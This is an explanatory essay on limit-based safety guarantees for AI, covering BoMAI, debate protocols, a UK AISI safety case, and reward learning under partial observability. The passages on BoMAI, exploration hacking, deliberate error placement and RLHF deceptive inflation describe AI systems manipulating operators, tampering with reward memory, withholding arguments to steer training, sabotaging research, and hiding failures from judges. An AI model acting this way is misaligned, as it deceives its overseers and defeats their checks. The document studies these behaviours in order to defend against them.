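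The proof first shows that the agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tries some plan only n times in such a situation. Consider a second environment, identical to the real one except that the next attempt would bring maximal rewards for ever. A program could simulate this environment, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too. But the agent's experience is the same in both environments until it makes that attempt, so it never makes it in the second one either. It misses the maximal rewards every time the situation recurs, so its shortfall does not approach zero, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

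The second step applies this to the plan that could cause E. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least ε, so the chance that E still hasn't happened after j separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^j, which approaches zero as j grows. If ε is 0.1%, that chance is at most 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. A second theorem gives a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. For them, either E happens or the situations that allow it stop recurring with any lasting frequency.

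The paper concludes that exploration destroys or incapacitates three known agents (BayesExp, Inq and one based on Thompson sampling), even if No Heaven is false. AIXI may escape this because it isn't asymptotically optimal and can decide to stop exploring. In a simplified example, a Bayesian agent chooses at each step between a familiar action with a reward of 0.5 and an untested one. It assigns a 50% chance to the untested action never giving a reward, and a 50% chance to it giving nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the untested action once at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent is better off with the familiar action, whereas a strongly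 asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying the other one forever.

As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he thought success unlikely and never tried, which was a mistake by the standard of asymptotic optimality.

The result is strong evidence against asymptotic optimality as a goal, but it does not show that an agent will be destroyed soon, because the theorem is itself a limit result and gives no date. It also applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, so it does not cover a system that stops exploring or explores only in ways someone has checked. Someone who dismisses all limit results as irrelevant to real systems could not consistently rely on this one. The result fits better with the limit test, since an idealised analysis exposed a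 flaw that more data and compute would not fix.

### A safety guarantee with an unknown starting date

One solution is to let a human do the exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which plans for itself but explores only by handing control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. The mentor must avoid disasters but doesn't have to be an expert. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

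Michael Cohen had already used this device in Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent designed to avoid seeking power and described in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types replies and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent earns nothing for the remaining steps. BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward from the current episode. That reward is fixed by the time its actions can affect the outside world, so gaining power outside the room would not increase it. A second person, the mentor, chooses the actions in some episodes, especially when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from watching.

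The sealed room is not enough, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work and could learn the wrong thing. One hypothesis is that its reward is the number the operator types, and another is that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both fit the data perfectly. But an agent that believes the second might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would eventually alter the memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call a model of the world "benign" if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode.

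To favour benign models, they penalise memory use. Each unit of memory that a model needs for its calculations during an episode multiplies its initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs five extra units starts with one hundred-thousandth of the weight. The idea is that a non-benign model has to keep track of the outside world during the episode as well as the room, so it should need more memory. The theorem is:

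lim(β→0) P(∃i₀ ∀i > i₀: BoMAI's model in episode i is benign) = 1

The probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode i₀ onwards can be made as close to 1 as desired by making the memory penalty severe enough. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. BoMAI's model eventually becomes accurate and, with a severe enough penalty, eventually needs no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Once both are true, the model must be benign under this assumption.

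The third fact is the paper's Space Requirements Assumption. The evidence for it is indirect. On a public leaderboard of learning agents, those that performed above the median used more memory in larger environments. The paper also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting. To satisfy this last assumption, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could run it.

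Even if every assumption is true, the theorem doesn't limit how late episode i₀ can come. Before then, BoMAI may plan with a non-benign model and see a reason to manipulate the operator. The mentor will probably control many of the early episodes, when BoMAI has most to learn, but the theorem doesn't turn this into a bound on the risk. It also doesn't give a value of β that would make the eventual result 99% likely, because that value depends on the weight BoMAI initially gives to a perfectly accurate model, which its designers don't know.

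In his 2019 post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen himself wrote that the result left something to be desired, because it did not guarantee that an agent would be safe for its entire lifetime. He argued that such a guarantee may be out of reach even for a very good design. Suppose an agent correctly learns what humans value from what it observes. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a positive probability of flipping exactly the bits needed to create that sequence. Nobody can then say that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Cohen thought the agent was still asymptotically safe, because flipped bits make up only a small share of the data over a long run and he expected a competent learner to cope with them.

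Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. If the disaster required 1,000 specific bits to flip, each with an independent chance of one in ten billion, its probability would be 10^(−10,000). Cohen used this example to show that lifetime safety with probability 1 is too strict a goal. Asymptotic safety seems too lenient, so Cohen asked whether algorithm designers could aim for anything in between.

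### Replies to Cohen's post

Several commenters thought there were better goals than asymptotic guarantees. One objected that the post's title claimed too much, since Cohen had only pointed out that researchers did not yet have concrete results for value learning beyond asymptotic safety. Given Cohen's generous assumption that the agent knows what counts as evidence about human values, the commenter expected that a PAC-type bound could limit the chance that the agent is still far from optimal at a given time. The commenter had not checked the relevant literature, but thought such a bound was probably unachievable for agents that must perform well in general environments. It seemed achievable for Markov decision processes, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

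One commenter doubted that cosmic rays would inevitably produce the fatal sequence, because they have only a finite time to do so and an agent with more data would probably need more evidence to change its mind. Cohen clarified that he had meant only that the probability of disaster is above zero. Another commenter suggested that cosmic rays stood for many other sources of risk, and that the argument was a useful warning against expecting perfect safety even from a flawless design.

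The most specific reply was that a method called delegative reinforcement learning was already "safe not just asymptotically". Its agent lets a human advisor choose the action whenever it isn't sure that its own choice is safe. The analysis assumes a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, an advisor who never enters a trap, and at least a small chance that the advisor takes the best action. Under these assumptions, the agent's regret, which includes its early losses, has an upper bound. The commenter had also extended the result to advisors with a small chance of causing lasting damage. The extension matters if people want an AI system to do things that no advisor could do safely alone, such as stopping a dangerous AI system.

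This answers the short-run argument, because a regret bound would no longer hold if the first N actions were replaced with arbitrary ones. But the protection against traps depends on the assumption that the advisor avoids them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complex and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger if an agent proposes one. In that case, a mentor who chooses every exploratory action can still be safe, but one who only vetoes an agent's proposals may not be.

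People in the thread disagreed about how often real mistakes are permanent. The proponent of delegative learning suggested replacing ergodicity with the weaker assumption that the advisor's actions never lead so far from the best course that returning would take too long. Someone answered that returning is usually impossible in the real world. The proponent replied that most reasonable-looking actions have no very important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could be approximately true and the guarantee approximately valid.

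## The middle view: a limit guarantee as one part of a safety case

UK AISI wants to combine theorems about the limit with separate evidence that training converges. It prefers this to relying on tests of current models, which it thinks may be too weak as evidence about more capable ones, or on full formal verification of a large AI system, which it thinks may be too hard.

Buhl and colleagues applied this plan to an imagined AI agent that does research for the company that built it. The agent is slightly better than humans at the work, but it might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. Their central evidence is a theorem about training, but they would add other arguments, such as tests of the agent's behaviour. They hope that several independent arguments could make a decent case even if each has flaws. For instance, if three arguments each had a 20% chance of wrongly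 clearing a dangerous agent, and their errors were independent, all three would clear it only 0.8% of the time. But independence is hard to get. For example, a theorem that assumes good human judges and a test scored by the same judges could easily both fail if those judges are poor.

### Debate with unlimited computing power

The agent learns through debate, a form of scalable oversight (methods for giving correct training feedback on work that humans cannot judge unaided). One AI system answers a question, a second, the critic, argues against the answer, and a human judge decides which of them wins the reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the programmer defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic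 then disputes a single step, which depends on which version of a library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

Suppose the disputed answer rests on a calculation of about a million steps. The first debater claims that both halves of the calculation are correct, and the opponent picks the half they think contains an error. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 20 rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. An opponent who always knows where the error is will expose every false answer, and a correct calculation will pass the check whichever halves the opponent picks.

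This idea leads to a strong theorem if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. The judge needs only polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Buhl and colleagues report that such a judge can settle any question in NEXP if the rules include cross-examination, which penalises a debater for inconsistent answers. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in exponential time. For a question 100 symbols long, checking the proof might take 2^100 steps, or about 10^30.

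The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of bits a judge must inspect grows at most logarithmically with the size of the circuit that computes the answer, so doubling the circuit's size adds only a constant number of bits.

### Obfuscated arguments

When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can win by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

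Her example is a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, has run the test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. Whichever interval he picks, Alice divides it again, and he still doesn't know where a factor is. If Alice splits each claim ten ways for six rounds and only one of the final claims is false, Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing which, so training would almost always reward Alice for lying.

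A debater with unlimited computing power would factor the number, so the NEXP theorem does not reveal this problem. Debate passes the limit test but can still teach dishonesty at any realistic scale. UK AISI acknowledges this and says theory predicts that debate will not converge to approximate honesty unless someone solves the problem.

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids obfuscation by making the debater write out the whole argument in a form that humans can check. In the software example, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up the main advantage of debate, that the debaters only have to spell out the part in dispute.

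### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, now called the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if his new estimates are inconsistent with his old one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when Bob's errors are revealed.

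Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater can find it. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Since her reward is proportional to his error, she gains little from obfuscation.

The proof shows that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can hold her gains from lying below a chosen limit η. The size of this Bob, counted in steps that may each consult Alice's own strategy, is of the order of

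q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims per round, n the length of the question and d the depth of the debate. The factor 2^(3q) is 262,144 for six subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the protocol is practical only if Alice uses few subclaims at a time. There is also a problem for anyone who wants to train Bob. The proof constructs him with an algorithm that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. It shows that a good enough Bob exists and is not too large, but not that training would find him.

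### The stability assumption

The price of the new rules is that Alice can no longer win with a delicate argument, even a correct one. Bob can defeat it by being slightly doubtful about many subclaims at once. She needs an argument whose conclusion would survive small errors in its parts. To make this precise, let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let M be the rule that combines them into a conclusion. Let z′ be a set of answers in which each one is wrong with probability at most ε, with any correlation between the errors. The argument is s-stable if, for every ε,

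P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ s · ε

(Brown-Cohen and colleagues write ρ for s, but ρ has another meaning in the regret bound below.)

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice argues that a majority do. Her conclusion falls only if flaws remove a quarter of the supporting studies. Removing a quarter at random would certainly overturn it, and each supporting study would have a 25% chance of being removed, so s is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, removing any one of those 50 overturns the conclusion. Removing one at random gives each a 2% chance of being removed, so s is 50. A mathematical proof that depends on all of its 1,000 steps has an s of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check mathematical subclaims, leaving debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

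If Alice knows the right answer but has only unstable arguments for it, she will lose on average. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since it rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one.

The main result about equilibrium requires Alice to have stable arguments, with subclaims she can answer, on all but a tiny fraction of questions. Training must also bring both debaters very close to an equilibrium in which Bob responds to a strategy that Alice has already fixed. If the fraction of exceptions and the distance from equilibrium are each at most ε/s^(d+1), Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With s = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.1%, the theorem guarantees that she is right at least 99.5% of the time. To meet its conditions, she can lack stable, answerable arguments on no more than about one question in four million. Each debater must also come within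 about a quarter of a millionth of the best reward available to it, on a scale where the reward for one round is at most 1. The guarantee does not cover a system outside that margin, though such a system might still be honest.

The proof's history is also a reason for some caution, because even the theorem in a safety case could turn out to be wrong. The protocol was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues based their sketch on it. An earlier version of the paper then had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of its authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

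*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random using prescribed probabilities. If she is lying, each pick has at least a 1/s chance of landing on a false subclaim. In the drug example, if there is no majority, at least a quarter of the studies Alice cites must be false, so a random pick has at least a 1/4 chance of landing on one. Over five rounds with s = 4, Bob catches a lie in at least one debate in 1,024 on average. With 99 subclaims in each round, checking every branch would mean checking about 9.5 billion.

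The new protocol also offers a stronger guarantee. Prover-estimator debate makes Alice honest on average over a distribution of questions, and Bob's right strategy depends on hers. Under Li and colleagues' rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. They expect this to make training more stable, but their proofs are about the game and do not show that training would find the honest strategies. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Finding a flaw takes on the order of s^d queries, which is about a million for s = 4 and ten rounds.

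### The four claims of the safety case

The theorem about the game supports only part of the argument that the research agent is safe. Buhl and colleagues divide the argument into four claims, which need different kinds of support.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Training has nearly reached an equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that efficient debaters exist at equilibrium, and empirical evidence that training found them |
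| Near equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of answers are wrong | A limit theorem, and empirical evidence that the judges are good |
| In use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher level ε | Continued training, and empirical evidence that it works as planned |
| Errors at rate ε cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome | Expert analysis of possible attacks, and a count of the errors |

The evidence for near-equilibrium is the weakest. A developer can check that further training brings little improvement and that the agent's answers look reasonable. But training may have settled on strategies that neither debater can improve by small changes, even though much better strategies exist. Buhl and colleagues point out that for games small enough to write out as a table, an algorithm can find this kind of equilibrium in polynomial time. They count this as weak evidence, since a debate between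 neural networks is not such a game, and they suspect convergence could be slow.

For the claim about errors near equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process that would take far too much computation to run. It would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about every final subclaim. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but not that the process itself is usually right. People may know some truths only from long experience and find them hard to defend step by step. A dishonest debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would miss the change. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure. They leave a blank where evidence that real research questions are stable would go.

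To keep the error rate low during deployment, the developer would continue training the agent with the same debate rewards. Debaters would argue about every answer and action, and the developer would update the agent after every k steps. Each finished research paper would also have to pass n separate debates. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass three only 0.1% of the time. Extra debates would not help against a paper that exploited a weakness the judges always have, because it would pass every one.

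### When errors are tolerable

The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues take this idea from Paul Christiano. The regret bound for continued training, O(ρk√T), assumes a perfect training objective. As before, ρ is the largest possible loss from a single decision, k is the number of decisions before retraining, and T is the total number of decisions. The setting counts as low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If a decision can cause a loss of at most $1,000 and retraining happens every 100 decisions, ρk is $100,000, which is minor for a project worth $10 billion but not for one worth $200,000.

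When training leaves some errors behind, the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T), as Buhl and colleagues note in a footnote. The first term, divided by the number of decisions T, shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the second stays constant. In the same example with ε′ = 0.1%, and ignoring constants, the remaining errors cost up to $1 per decision for as long as the agent runs, even if it has converged perfectly. They become the larger part of the total after ten billion decisions. This continuing loss is acceptable only if the developer can afford it.

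The low-stakes condition also rules out traps, and Buhl and colleagues try to meet it by designing the agent's surroundings. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. A separate copy of the model can advise researchers, but it cannot run code.

This approach would not work for a system that must act directly in the world and could do great harm with one decision. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be of this kind. They hope that safer early systems could help with the research needed to align later ones, or that debate could check several candidate actions before a system carries any out. They are not confident that either extension will work.

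### Exploration hacking

A model is exploration hacking when it deliberately avoids a good strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. In debate, the model might withhold a convincing counterargument to keep humans from learning about it.

Ordinary signs of convergence would not reveal this. Suppose the model uses an honest, winning argument only once in a billion debates. After ten million debates, there is a 99% chance that it has never used the argument. Its rewards may have levelled off long before then, just as they would at a true equilibrium.

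Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. They prefer asking whether it is passing up reward to asking whether it has hidden goals, because reward is measurable and goals are hard to define. One of their early ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed and see whether her reward falls. But they do not know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call the lack of one a major gap. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching equilibrium, but say this is mostly a hunch.

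### Errors that a model can place

The other gap concerns the errors that remain after successful training. Suppose the agent takes 1,000,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, which allows 1,000 bad actions, and that sabotaging an important result would take bad actions at ten particular points. If failures are random and independent, the chance that all ten actions go wrong is 0.001^10, or 10^(−30). But if the agent can choose where to fail, it can place ten of its 1,000 errors at those points and sabotage the result with the same 0.1% error rate.

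Because Buhl and colleagues have no good way of telling where the judges will miss an error, they treat every remaining error as if a hostile and highly competent system had chosen it. They define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and require the agent to make fewer than Z errors in a single run. If Z is ten, a run of a million actions needs an error rate below 0.001%. If the error rate is 0.1%, the developer could instead reset the data centre after every 5,000 actions, which would leave an average of five errors per run.

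A run could still be dangerous despite that average. A million actions make 200 runs of 5,000. An agent that behaved perfectly in 199 of them and made 1,000 errors in the other would also have an overall error rate of 0.1%. Resetting its memory might not prevent this, because the agent could choose the run by its subject, such as a topic that comes up once in 200 tasks. A theorem that limits only the average error over all questions doesn't rule this out. Retraining could stop the errors partway through the run, but only if debate catches at least some of them. The calculation is safe only if the limit on errors holds within each run.

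Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their sketch could not yet support a strong alignment argument, though they thought improving the techniques behind it could make the argument much stronger. UK AISI also said it was far from being able to build a safety case on asymptotic guarantees.

### Later evidence about convergence

Researchers can prove convergence for simplified versions of debate. Chen et al. and Buzaglo et al. treated debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs and gave learning methods whose average play approaches an equilibrium. But average play can converge while the current strategies keep changing. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the moves forever and still play each a third of the time. The results also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) drops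 that assumption. In its model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides, learn only the verdict after each round, and never see the true answer.

One of their examples has a single yes-or-no question. The Proposer gives an answer and chooses one of two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the truth whatever the Responder does, while the other is inconclusive and the judge adopts the Responder's reply. Neither debater knows which argument is which, and the Proposer sensibly keeps its answer and argument until it loses. It has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the Responder agrees with that answer, the Proposer wins every round and repeats the mistake forever. Over a million rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at least 250,000, while the Proposer expects to lose at most 1.5 rounds.

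The agreeable Responder plays optimally by the measure used in earlier work, which is worst-case performance. The Proposer might have an unbeatable argument, so any strategy could lose every round. Lechner and colleagues instead measure the Responder's regret, which excludes losses it could not have avoided. A Responder that minimises regret contradicts the Proposer every time, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. The example is artificial, but it shows that a debater can almost stop losing without having learned the truth. A developer who took steady rewards as a sign of honesty would be misled, even though neither debater is deliberately holding anything back.

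Minimising regret is not always enough. In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. All the judges that the debaters consider possible agree on the true answer to every question but one, so cooperating debaters can make a mistake only on that question. Opposed debaters compete for verdicts, and a true answer can lose if the Proposer defends it with the wrong argument. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. But they define cooperation as working together to minimise mistakes. For a model that might be dishonest, this definition assumes much of what alignment training is supposed to achieve.

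Their results about judges are more troubling for the safety case. In ordinary online learning, a learner that receives wrong feedback in k rounds can keep its mistakes to about k plus a smaller amount. In debate, k misjudged rounds can force a number of mistakes proportional to kd, where d is the number that the best deterministic learner might make even with a perfect judge. With 1,000 misjudged rounds and d = 10, the learner could make on the order of 10,000 mistakes instead of a little over 1,000. A judge's random errors do not always average out during training, although Buhl and colleagues expected them to. In one constructed example, the misjudged rounds are drawn at random in advance, and every learning strategy still makes, on average, at least one and a half times as many mistakes as the judge. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real debates resemble them.

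Experiments have mostly addressed the narrower question of whether debate helps a judge recognise correct answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model solve programming and logic puzzles and a weaker model judge whether each solution was right. In the comparison condition, the solver argued for its own solution. In the debate condition, a critic also gave its opinion and was free to agree. The tests used 976 programming problems, 120 logic puzzles and five pairings of models.

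Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judges often summarised its opinion instead of checking it. Among the correct verdicts that reviewers examined, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of those from the comparison condition, but in only 16–31% of those with a critic.

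Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed little. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that criticism improves training feedback, but little support for the recursive structure the theorems rely on. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the judges' verdicts, and they say they did not test the full safety case, which also depends on convergence and exploration.

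Related methods have had some use at scale. Li and colleagues mention a large training effort in mathematics in which one model criticised proofs and another criticised the criticisms. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

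## What the test has found: preference learning that fails even with unlimited data

The limit test is useful only if it finds flaws that researchers would otherwise try to fix with more data. Preference learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices or judgements, is a good place to look because several theorems address whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the right answer (identifiability).

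### A judge who cannot see the failures

Many chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a developer uses this method to choose between two policies for installing software. Policy A succeeds in 60% of runs and shows an error message when it fails. Policy B succeeds in 50% but hides its error messages. The judge sees only the screen, so B's failures look like successes. If a run that looks successful is worth 1 and a visible failure is worth 0, the learned scores approach 0.6 for A and 1.0 for B as comparisons accumulate. The true values are 0.6 and 0.5, so training selects the worse policy.

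More data makes the developer more confident in this mistake. If the judge picks whichever run looks better, and tosses a coin when both look fine, B wins 70% of comparisons. After ten comparisons, there is about a 5% chance that A has won more. After 100, the chance is about one in 110,000.

Being suspicious of every clean-looking run doesn't help the judge either. If they assume that 30% of these runs contain a hidden failure, they will value each one at 0.7, whichever policy produced it. A's score falls to 0.42 and B's to 0.7, so B still ranks higher.

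Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, the AI system sees everything, while the judge sees part of what happened and forms beliefs about the rest. They show that with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy whose results look best to the judge. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as the judge sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates a run, counting zero when they do not, and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then:

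J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

For policy B, this is 1.0 = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0. If the policy that RLHF selects does not maximise J, and the truly best policy does not maximise J_obs, then the selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, whether or not the system intends to deceive. The second is overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The theorem assumes that what the judge sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise. It also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that doesn't use a separate reward model.

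Standard RLHF fails here because it assumes that the judge sees everything. One remedy is to drop that assumption and give the learning algorithm a correct model of what the judge believes after each observation. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback then determines the value G of every possible course of events, up to a constant c and an ambiguity G′:

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ ∈ ker **B** ∩ im Γ

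Here G̃ is any set of values that fits the feedback. The matrix **B** converts the values of sequences of events into the values the judge expects given what they saw, and ker **B** contains the changes that cancel out in all these expectations. The other condition, im Γ, restricts G′ to changes that some reward function could produce. In one of the paper's examples, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was set to hide errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely and the feedback implies an average value of 5, the true values might be 5 and 5, or −20 for showing errors and 30 for hiding them. An algorithm that learned the second pair would still train the system to hide errors.

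Sometimes the ambiguity vanishes and the remedy works. Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in four small cases with a simulated judge, using the judge's exact choice probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited comparisons. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted some remaining ambiguity. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the judge cause only small errors in the learned values. But nobody has such a model for real judges, and real judges do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

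### What unlimited data reveals when nothing is hidden

If the judge does see everything, unlimited comparisons can reveal a great deal. A common assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose the better of two options more reliably when the difference in value is larger. The probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where β measures how reliable the judge is. With β = 1, someone who chooses an option 73% of the time values it one unit more than the alternative, and someone who chooses it 88% of the time values it two units more. Enough repeated choices therefore reveal the size of every difference.

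Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a judge who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who sometimes does. A judge who always picks the better option reveals only the order of the options. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to one person and 0, 9 and 10 to another. Both people rank the outcomes in the same order, but the first should prefer a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes, worth 5 on average, to the middle outcome for certain, while the second should prefer the middle outcome. The system could not learn which person it was serving from any number of error-free comparisons between the three outcomes.

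Skalse and colleagues also give a condition for when this kind of ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) the thing the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. If R* is the true reward function, the data are sufficient when, for every R′,

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

In other words, every reward function that fits the data must lead to the same result. Most of the data sources studied in the paper meet this condition if the developer only wants the best policy in the environment where the data came from, although error-free comparisons do not. So even though infinite data rarely determine a unique reward function, a developer who learns the wrong one may still get the right behaviour from it.

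The problem arises when the environment changes. Suppose an expert driver demonstrates a route on which half of all deliveries arrive on time. The true reward is 10 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one, which averages 5. A false reward of −90 for an on-time delivery and 100 for a late one also averages 5, so the expert would drive the same way under either. In another city, the same action gets 60% of deliveries on time, so the true reward averages 6 and the false one averages −14.

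Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large. Whatever average reward we choose for each action whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, some reward function produces those averages there and still fits unlimited demonstrations from the old one. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. This particular ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the action and the situation in which the agent takes it.

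Another remedy is to collect a different kind of data. If the learner also knew the average reward in each city, 5 and 6, only rewards of 10 and 0 would fit. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always reduces the ambiguity if neither source's ambiguity contains the other's. They also find that most sources are ambiguous in similar ways within a single environment, so data from several environments may be more useful than several kinds of data from one.

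### When the learner does not know how people go wrong

These results all assume that the learner knows how people's choices relate to what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It discusses an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. Psychologists call this anchoring and regard it as a bias, but a learner that only observes the payments could equally conclude that people with high numbers want chocolate more.

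Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R, which describes what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. The learner has to recover R from the behaviour π = p(R). They assume that it already knows π perfectly, so it could predict everything the person will do and further observation would teach it nothing. Their first theorem is:

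For every behaviour π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π. The person might be rational and want what they choose, want the exact opposite and choose wrongly every time, or want nothing and act from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann then apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward function consistent with the evidence gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

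Results like this are common in learning theory, and researchers usually get around them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity is not enough here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Adding a few lines to any program for the person's behaviour produces the explanation that they want nothing and act from habit, so this explanation is always close to the simplest. Adding two minus signs to any sensible pair of a planner and a reward function produces a person who wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want.

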